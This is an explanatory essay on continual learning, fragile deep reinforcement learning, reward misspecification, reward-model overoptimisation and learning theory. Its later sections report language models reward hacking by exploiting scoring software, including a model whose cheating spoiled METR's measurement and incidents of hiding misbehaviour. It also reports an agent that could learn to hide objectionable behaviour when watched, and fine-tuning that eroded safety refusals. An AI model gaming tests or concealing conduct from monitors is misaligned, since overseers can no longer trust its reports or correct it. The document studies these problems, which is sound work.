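In Sutton's chess example, capturing a piece raises the agent's predicted chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. The reward $r$ is 0 because the game isn't over, so with the discount factor $\gamma$ at 1, the error $\delta$ is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The agent reinforces the move and also raises its estimate of the position before the capture.

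The predictions improve first for the last positions in a game, then for earlier ones. Suppose a game passes through positions A, B and C and ends in a win, which is worth 1. The prediction for each position starts at 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| After | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Game 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Game 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The win takes three games to affect A, but someone who hopes to sell a start-up after ten years can't repeat those years. She can tell that a first big customer is good news only because of what she already knows about business, which suggests that prior knowledge matters more as rewards become rarer.

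### Learning without changing the weights

The big world argument shows that an agent has to learn while it is in use. This counts against language models only if they can't learn that way with fixed weights. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that an agent may adapt "by any means", including in context, by using earlier parts of its input.

After training, language models can still learn from what is in their context. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games while playing them on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that a model can learn a lot this way. But the context has limited room. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would fill a million-token context in less than two months.

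Developers can extend a model's memory by storing notes outside the network and retrieving them when needed. When Huang mentioned that chatbots remember things about her, Sutton replied that their weights never change. He wants networks to keep forming new concepts after training, as they did during it. A note can record that a client dislikes phone calls, but it is hard to write down how to recognise a bad weld by eye. Javed gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. They can learn to walk again by watching their feet, but it takes two or three years, and a note telling them to look at their feet wouldn't be enough.

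Periodic retraining does change the weights. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on everything, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Updating the existing model in batches is cheaper. Javed accepts that Cursor, which makes programming software, practises continual learning when it updates its models with data from many users, but he objects that this is inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy one particular thing.

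Patel replied to Sutton that language models are a good place to start. He expects most future computation to go into learning from experience, with a language model as the base. Javed came close to agreeing in 2026, when he said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked and that the big disagreement was about what happens afterwards. But he still wants to train a new model from scratch, because his algorithms have to learn how to learn during the original training. His remaining disagreement with Patel is much smaller than the one over whether language models are a dead end.

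### Measured forgetting in language models

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models kept training on one fact after another, updating weights that earlier facts had already changed. Models were better at using a fact to answer new questions when they trained on varied examples of it than when they trained on the same wording repeatedly. Sometimes a model stopped answering correctly but still assigned the fact a raised probability, so some forgetting is a failure to use knowledge that the network still holds.

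Updating a model can make it forget much of what it learned before. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model retained 31% of its recall on the first task after four sequential updates. The method confines changes to a limited space around the original weights. Each update left about 82.5% of the remaining space, so ten updates would leave about 15% if that rate continued.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output weights for tokens that rarely appear in the new data. At every position, training raises the probability of the actual next token and lowers that of all the others, so a token that never appears in the new text is only ever made less likely. The slopes behind these changes are tiny, but Adam, the most widely used version of gradient descent, divides each slope by its recent typical size, so even tiny slopes produce full-sized steps if they are steady.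 If a model trains only on Korean text, for example, the probabilities of tokens for French words can fall steadily.

A small change to Adam removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven configurations, without harming new learning. Adding replay raised the reduction to 80% in one of them. Dohare and colleagues had also found that Adam made loss of plasticity much worse. Both results support Sutton's view that standard training algorithms are badly suited to continual learning. They also suggest that developers can fix part of the problem without giving up language models.

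The remaining forgetting could still add up. If each daily update erased 1% of what was left of an old skill, a model would have less than 3% of the skill after a year. With two thirds less forgetting per update, it would have about 30%.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's forecast that systems built on human knowledge will lose is based on what he called "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises his argument that the biggest advances came from machines that used massive computation and little built-in knowledge. Researchers who build in their own knowledge get better results at first, but others overtake them with search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster.

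The history mostly supports him. Chess programs won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and speech recognition improved when statistical methods replaced rules about how people produce sounds.

Sutton says language models are both a positive and a negative example of the argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". They scale with computation, but they depend on text that people wrote. The methods that lost out in the essay's history mostly relied on rules and features that researchers designed by hand. A language model learns its knowledge, so the human origin of that knowledge may not limit the model in the same way. Running out of text could limit it, though, and reinforcement learning after pretraining is one way around that.

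AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as a sign of the new era, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Nearly all its data came from experience, as Sutton would want, but it still began with human knowledge, as Patel would want. AlphaZero could skip that first step because it had the exact rules of each game and could play without limit, but few jobs have exact rules or allow unlimited practice.

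The induction is therefore good evidence that learning from experience will become more important, but weaker evidence that such learning must begin from nothing. Sutton told Patel that the induction was an observation about 70 years of history and needn't apply to the next 70.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Freezing a model's weights preserves corrections and keeps test results valid. Sutton says that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people corrected it in post-training and then froze it. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, we can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. This estimate applies only to the weights that were tested. If a million users each train their own copy, the developer will not have tested any of the resulting networks.

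New training can damage safe behaviour as well as other skills. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo more willing to help with harmful requests. Testing only the new skill wouldn't have revealed this, so developers would have to repeat the old safety tests after each update. That is feasible for a model updated monthly, but not for an agent that learns from every interaction.

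Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also say that an agent that keeps learning could cope with broken hardware, or notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to them, points out that the same agent could learn to recognise when people are monitoring it and hide what they would object to. If human disapproval lowers the agent's reward, the agent could avoid that loss either by stopping the behaviour or by hiding it.

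Copies of an AI would face another risk if they shared what they had learned. Sutton told Patel that you could "lose your mind this way", because knowledge brought in from another copy might contain something like a virus and take over.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because its context and stored notes also affect what it does. An operator can delete a bad note and leave the rest alone, but a bad weight update is harder to remove because later updates build on it. Restoring weights saved before the update removes it, but also discards everything useful the system has learned since.

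## Fragile training and misdirected rewards in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, needs training that works and a reward that measures the right thing. Around 2018, several researchers in deep RL (reinforcement learning with deep networks) warned that training often failed and that rewards often measured the wrong thing.

The best-known warning came from Irpan, who was working on robots at Google. Whenever someone asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. He believed deep RL could work eventually, and suggested asking him again in a few years.

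Besides needing so much practice, deep RL kept losing to simpler methods. In 2012 Yuval Tassa and colleagues had made simulated robots move well with model-predictive control, which plans with a model of the physics and needs no training. A standard search program also beat DQN at Atari games. The planners could use the simulator to check what each action would do, while the RL agents had to find out by trying. Irpan admitted that this made the comparisons unfair, but the unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants a working robot.

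Recht (2020), in *What We've Learned to Control*, compared two real robots that catch a ball in a cup. DeepMind's robot used deep RL, two cameras and a cup the size of a wastepaper basket, and took three days to train. Francesco Borrelli's robot used one camera, simple Newtonian physics and model-predictive control, and succeeded with an ordinary toy cup. Recht was baffled that so few machine-learning theorists studied model-predictive control. His example suits that method, though, because a few well-known equations describe the motion of a ball and cup, and nobody has equations like that for folding laundry.

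### Results that depend on luck

A number called the random seed determines all the random choices in training an RL agent, such as its starting weights and the first actions it tries. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest standard tasks, changing only the seed, and three of the runs failed. In supervised learning he would have taken this as a sign of a bug, but in RL he couldn't tell a bug from bad luck. He quotes an earlier online comment in which Karpathy made the same complaint, writing that supervised learning "wants to work" whereas RL "must be forced to work".

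Irpan's explanation was that an RL agent collects its own training data. If an agent happens to find a reward early, it learns from it, behaves better and so collects better data. An unlucky agent finds nothing worth learning from, and may become increasingly confident that nothing it tries will help.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how badly this could mislead researchers. They trained TRPO, a popular algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, again changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, although the difference was due only to chance. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits will show a large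 difference, and the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

A simple calculation suggests that chance would often make identical algorithms look different when each is run only a few times. Suppose two researchers unknowingly test the same algorithm, which works in 70% of runs, and each runs it five times with different random seeds. About 30% of the time, one of them will get at least two more successes than the other, a gap of at least 40 percentage points. With 100 runs each, a gap that large would almost never occur. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

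Details that papers often left out also affected the results. Henderson's team ran three published versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Another algorithm, PPO, scored 2,790 on a hopping task when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units.

Researchers have since developed better statistics. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed discarding the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging, and reporting the uncertainty in the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that several widely cited improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed when results were analyzed this way. The problem persists, and a 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still warns readers not to treat a single lucky seed as evidence.

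### Walking robots without neural networks

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, asked how simple a method could be and still solve the standard simulated walking tasks. Their policy has no neural network. It computes the force on each joint as a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, and training works as follows:

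1. Start with a table of weights $M$, all zero.
2. Choose a random change to the weights, $\delta$.
3. Run the robot once with a little of the change added, and once with the same amount subtracted.
4. Do this for $N$ random changes, then move the weights towards the versions that earned more reward:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[r(M+\nu\delta_k)-r(M-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k$$

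Here $r$ is the total reward in a run, $\nu$ is the size of the trial changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ stops the steps from growing as rewards become more variable. The best version also puts all the sensor readings on the same scale and ignores the least promising changes. The basic method is at least 50 years old.

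The table shows how many attempts this method and TRPO with a neural network needed to reach a target score.

| Simulated robot | Random search | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 73,500 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 14,250 |

On the humanoid, the hardest of the tasks, random search found policies with the highest reward anyone had reported. Half of 100 runs reached a good score within 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors, while TRPO took about a day.

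The comparison was imperfect because Mania and colleagues tuned their method for each task but took the other methods' results from earlier papers, sometimes reading them off charts. Random search also did worse on some tasks. On HalfCheetah it reached 5,024 after 10 million steps, while SAC, a newer deep RL method, reached about 11,500. Its results also varied with the random seed. Across 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. Some of the humanoids it trained hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

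The result shows that these walking tasks, on which researchers had been comparing increasingly complicated algorithms, didn't need deep networks. It isn't evidence against RL, because random search is a form of model-free RL that learns from reward by trial and error. But the policy didn't have to learn to see, and a weighted sum of pixels probably wouldn't do as well on tasks that require vision.

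### How the criticisms have aged

Deep RL has since worked on real robots. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, though it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues took a four-legged robot on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in the time recommended for people. In 2023 a drone trained by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Irpan had pointed out that Boston Dynamics, the company most people associate with robots, didn't use RL. By 2024 it had added RL to the software that controls its robot dog.

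These robots did most or all of their learning in simulators. Developers randomly vary the simulated friction, weights and delays, so that the policy has to work under all of them and the real world becomes one more variation. Irpan had named this as a promising direction. Simulation makes extensive practice feasible but doesn't reduce the amount needed, since OpenAI's experiments with the cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

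The drone results are also a partial answer to Recht. In 2023 Yunlong Song and colleagues compared RL with optimal control, the family of methods that includes model-predictive control, and found that RL performed better. They concluded that RL's advantage was that it could optimise a better objective, not that it was better at optimising. The optimal-control system first planned a path and then followed it as closely as it could, while the RL policy learned directly to get through the gates as fast as possible.

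Irpan also suggested using RL only to fine-tune a system that had already learned another way, as developers of language models now do. Early luck should matter less after pretraining. But outsiders can't easily check how stable this training is, because few can afford to repeat a large run even once, let alone with ten seeds.

### A wrong reward, a rare reward and a poor habit

A working algorithm can still learn the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for collecting bonuses along the course. The agent found a place where the bonuses kept reappearing and went round in circles collecting them. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

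Irpan describes a similar case from 2017, in which Ivaylo Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. In some runs the arm learned to tip the block over instead. Turning a 4 cm tall block upside down raises its bottom face by 4 cm, as much as lifting the block 4 cm would.

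Rewards are hard to specify because they have to correctly rank any behaviour that training might find, and a designer usually checks only the few kinds that come to mind. Correcting one mistake may lead to another. In a story Irpan heard second-hand, a simulated robot was supposed to hammer in a nail but punched it in with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

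Rewarding only the final result, such as a finished stack, would specify the task correctly, but the arm may earn that reward too rarely to learn from it, as happened with Karpathy's early web agent. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, even though these can mislead the agent.

Even a correct and frequent reward doesn't guarantee success. HalfCheetah is rewarded for moving forward, which is what its designers want, but in one of Irpan's examples it learned to do this on its back. He guesses that it first learned to fall forward, which earned more than standing still, and then to flip over, which earned slightly more again. Once it was on its back, wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running. Running would have earned more, but every small change to what it was already doing reduced its reward. This is a local optimum, like those that critics once expected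 to trap neural networks. Irpan thinks such cases are much more common than exploitation of a faulty reward.

To find out which of these things has gone wrong, we can compare the behaviour the designer wanted with the behaviour the agent learned:

| Which would earn more? | What the agent experienced | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned behaviour | Plenty of reward | Wrong reward | Boat collecting bonuses |
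| The wanted behaviour | Almost no reward | Reward too rare | Arm paid only for a finished stack |
| The wanted behaviour | Plenty of reward | Poor local solution | Runner on its back |

More training can make the first problem worse. It may solve the second if the agent eventually gets lucky. Solving the third requires the agent to try something very different from what it usually does.

There is one way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this works if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

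$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any measure of how promising a state is and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is the boat's distance along the course. Moving from 300 metres to 500 earns 200 points, and going back loses 200, so driving in circles earns nothing. With the block, the arm would still gain something by tipping it over, but finishing the stack would remain the best policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy, so it could still get stuck with a tipped block.

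### Optimising a learned reward too far

Writing a formula for good text is even harder. Romain Paulus and colleagues at Salesforce trained a model to write summaries that shared as many words and phrases as possible with human-written ones. Irpan reports that the model got the highest score but produced fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race." The team chose a different model in the end.

Chatbot developers usually have people compare pairs of answers instead, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to get high scores from the reward model. Since the reward model only approximates people's preferences, training the language model too much on its scores should eventually make the answers worse.

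Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons. Finally, they trained a language model to score highly on a smaller reward model and measured how the true reward changed.

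They measured how far training had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers under the trained model $\pi$ with those under the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

If a model starts out choosing evenly among eight answers and ends up always giving the same one, the divergence is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the true reward followed the formula

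$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The term with $\alpha$ is the benefit of moving towards answers that the reward model prefers. The term with $\beta$ is the cost of exploiting its mistakes, which is small at first but eventually grows faster than the benefit. For example, with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| $d$ | Divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
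| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (highest) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

By the last row, the model is worse than it was before training, although its reward model's score may still be rising. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ in this example would move the peak to a $d$ of about 20 and raise the highest true reward to about 5.

Gao and colleagues think some answers get high scores only because the reward model's scores contain random errors. If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, only half of any apparent improvement is real. This makes progress slower than it looks, but doesn't by itself cause a decline. They think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after the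 extra length has stopped helping. The decline is thus another failure of generalization, and training pushes the language model toward the cases where the reward model fails.

The experiment uses a large reward model in place of people, so it leaves out the errors people can make when judging answers. But the pattern has turned up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions raised its reward from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, it was citing more sources and using more legal jargon. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence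 Research Institute, which warns of extreme risks from AI, gives a stranger example. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Models trained with it started to mention them, OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, and several models became fixated on creatures.

Developers can stop training early or penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, the penalty was no better than stopping early. It is also hard to know in advance where to stop. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a variant of this training that encourages varied answers instead of penalising divergence. It reports that a model with 2.8 billion weights over-optimised severely at divergences that did not immediately do such damage to a smaller model or a larger one.

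Collecting more human judgments helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that developers allow. If $K$ isn't the constraint, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 22%. Their proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of others. Real reward models do learn from similar answers, but the formula also fitted experiments with real language models very well.

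### Is reward enough?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton published "Reward is enough", which makes the boldest claim for RL. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Getting a lot of reward in a complicated environment takes many abilities, even if the reward is simple. A squirrel that needs nuts has to see, move, remember where it buried them, and deal with other squirrels.
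2. An agent that gets enough reward must therefore have these abilities, and nobody has to specify a separate goal for each.
3. An agent can learn to maximise reward by trial and error.
4. So a powerful enough RL agent in a rich enough environment could develop general intelligence.

The first two steps are plausible, but they shift most of the difficulty to the environment. Atari agents maximised their scores without learning social skills, because the games didn't require them. Someone has to supply an environment that requires them, and training in the real world is slow and expensive.

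Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" that a single number represents conflicting goals poorly. Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety if it is reckless, 0 and 10 if it is careful, and 4 and 4 if it compromises. If its reward is a weighted average of the two scores, one of the extremes always earns at least 5, so the robot will never compromise. But if the reward is the lower of the two scores, which is also a single number, the compromise earns the most. The example is therefore a stronger argument against adding goals together, as designers usually do, than against using a single number. Vamplew's team also argued that an agent that keeps its goals separate can adapt more easily when people's priorities change.

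David Abel and colleagues, who included Precup and Singh, proved in 2021 that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and can turn left or right in each. We want it to turn the same way in both rooms, but don't care which way. The total reward for left-left plus right-right equals the total for left-right plus right-left, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So the two policies we want can't both earn more than the two we don't want. The same contradiction stops a single threshold unit from computing exclusive-or, and the remedy is similar. If the state includes the agent's last turn, the designer can reward repeating it.

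The third step is the weakest. Silver and his co-authors said they couldn't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and without pretraining the amount may be impractically large. Evolution produced intelligence from something like a simple reward, but it took billions of years. The claim that reward is enough may therefore be true in principle but of little use to anyone building a system. LeCun, in his cake analogy, expects most learning to come from something other than reward.

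The argument also leaves open whether the resulting abilities would be useful to people. An agent that finds a loophole in its reward is good evidence that maximising reward produces ingenuity. The boat agent therefore fits the hypothesis, even though it didn't finish the race.

### Models that cheat on their tests

Language models have also got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring software or task set-up instead of doing the work, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, METR counted 39 cases in 128 runs, about 30%. METR thinks the rate was higher on the research tasks because the models could see how the scoring worked.

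The models could correctly describe what people wanted. When METR asked, they answered that users wouldn't approve of cheating, and they disavowed it. Asking for honest work didn't reliably reduce cheating. MIRI lists results in which a model reward-hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

Models that cheat on METR's tests gain nothing by it, because the tests aren't used to train them. They probably cheat because cheating sometimes worked in training. If a program rewards a model whenever its code passes some tests, and the model finds a way to pass them without solving the problem, training will make that behaviour more likely. Automatic checks avoid some weaknesses of learned reward models, but they have loopholes of their own.

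By June 2026 the problem was serious enough to spoil a measurement. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
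| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if we exclude the attempts where it cheated. The 40% figure is too low if the model could have honestly solved any of the tasks it cheated on, and the 80% figure is too high if it couldn't have solved all of them. Excluding those attempts works only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. For Sol, excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

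METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest is about level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Other test results and the long-term trend led METR to believe Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions.

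METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. But some incidents OpenAI reported involved attempts to hide misbehaviour. METR warned that if a future model appeared to behave much better, it might only have learned to avoid detection, and that ordinary tests before release couldn't rule this out.

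## Missing theory and inflated expectations

Researchers mostly find out whether a neural network design works by training it, and often can't explain the result afterwards. Nobody can calculate how well it will work in advance, the way an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear. Ali Rahimi of Google complained about this in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and started one of the field's best-known quarrels.

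### The alchemy dispute

When Rahimi and Recht won a test-of-time award for a ten-year-old paper, Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant this partly as praise, because alchemists made real discoveries in metalworking and glass-making. But they also thought they could turn base metals into gold. He said alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that affect health care and elections.

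Rahimi gave the example of an engineer who wrote to him after another team changed how Google's training software rounded numbers. The error rate of the engineer's network had jumped from under 25% to 99.97%. Rahimi also showed gradient descent stalling on a tiny two-layer network that an older algorithm fitted easily.

Another example was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers inside a network so that they have a similar average and spread in every batch of training examples. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Rahimi doubted that anyone had shown this. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed that the explanation was wrong. They added random noise after the rescaling, which made the inputs shift more than in a network without batch normalisation, but the network still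 trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics, because theorists won't study something complicated until it matters in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years when nobody could prove that training would converge, even though it did in practice. He compared using only methods that have a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

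LeCun's history is broadly right, but it doesn't settle what people should do while they wait for the theory. Steam boilers kept exploding for much of the nineteenth century. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) makes a less comforting comparison to cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory, when a cipher could seem secure until someone broke it.

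In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the field. He said the problem was teaching rather than theory. Experts like LeCun had built good intuitions through years of experiments, he said, but newcomers couldn't learn them because researchers discussed whole models instead of small building blocks. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems". *Google AI Expert*, a news report on a later talk, says that in 2018 he and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and run basic sanity checks on the results. Neither step requires theory, and both would have helped in deep RL, where a lucky random seed could be mistaken for a better algorithm.

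### Networks that memorised random labels

Recht had also worked on the experiment that best shows what theorists couldn't explain. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (this Bengio is Samy, not Yoshua), took the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and gave each one a random label. One frog might become a truck and the next a ship. They then trained standard networks on these pictures without changing any settings. These are the results for a small version of Google's Inception network:

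| Labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

Random labels contain no pattern, so the network must have memorised them. Memorising them took only somewhat longer than learning the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could even memorise labels for pictures of pure noise.

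Even a network with one hidden layer can memorise any labels for its training examples. Zhang and colleagues proved that $2n + d$ weights are enough for $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The network first turns each example into a different number. Suppose three examples become 1, 2 and 3, and the outputs should be 1, 0 and 1. Three hidden units have thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each outputs how far the number exceeds its threshold, or zero if it doesn't.

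- The first example activates only the first unit, which outputs 0.5, so that unit needs an output weight of 2.
- The second example activates two units, with outputs of 1.5 and 0.5. The first contributes 3, so the second needs a weight of −6.
- The third example activates all three units. The first two contribute 5 and −9, so the third needs a weight of 10.

Every further example brings in one new unit, whose weight corrects whatever the others got wrong.

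This is a problem for classical learning theory, in which a good training score is evidence of learning only if the model couldn't have fitted just anything. A straight line that passes close to a hundred points has probably found a real pattern, because no line would fit a hundred random ones. A network that can fit any labels could score well in training without finding a pattern, and this one's training score was the same in both rows of the table. The usual remedy is to restrain the network, for example by penalising large weights, but this helped only a little. The network reached 86% on new pictures with no such restraints and 89% with two common ones.

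The classical theorems are still true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that they guarantee good results for models of limited flexibility but don't imply that more flexible models will do badly. They give no useful guarantees about the networks people use.

### Can existing theory explain it?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had the right tools all along. His simplest example is a polynomial with powers of $x$ up to 150. Training makes it fit the data but adds a penalty

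$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

which makes high powers more expensive than low ones. If the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial will choose the line, because that is the cheapest perfect fit. If they are random, it will use the high powers to bend through every point. So a polynomial can also memorise noise and still learn well from orderly data. What matters, Wilson argues, is which of the perfect fits a model prefers, not how many it could produce.

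A much older theorem makes this precise. Before looking at the data, give every possible network $h$ a weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. A natural choice is to give a network that takes $b$ bits to describe a weight of $2^{-b}$, so that shorter descriptions get better guarantees.

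This theorem can give different error limits for the two rows of the table. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits. For a description of that length, the formula limits the error to 107% with 95% confidence, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100% anyway. If a network that fitted the true labels had a description of 1,440 bits, the formula would limit its error to 10% with the same confidence.

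But 1,440 bits is 180 bytes, and the Inception network had more than 1.6 million weights. Researchers have compressed networks a great deal, though not that far. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by using some of the training pictures to choose the weights $P(h)$ and the rest to compute the bound. Without this, they could guarantee only about 58% error. That is better than guessing, which gives 90%, but a developer would learn far more from testing the network on a thousand held-out pictures.

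Sterkenburg and colleagues' deeper objection is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For any network, however complicated, someone could invent a code that gives it a short description. The theorem holds for every code, but it gives a useful guarantee only if the network that fits the data happens to have a short description in the code chosen beforehand. So the explanation needs a further premise, that the patterns in real data are simple in the same ways as the functions networks tend to learn. Wilson cites evidence that both networks and real data tend towards simplicity, but this is an empirical finding that the theorem can't explain. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that real data may be simple partly because people choose and tidy it. If so, a network could do worse on data that nobody has tidied.

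Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists the way networks learn their own representations as one of its truly distinctive features. His argument shows that memorising noise needn't prevent a network from learning. It doesn't explain why changing the rounding ruined a network, and the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

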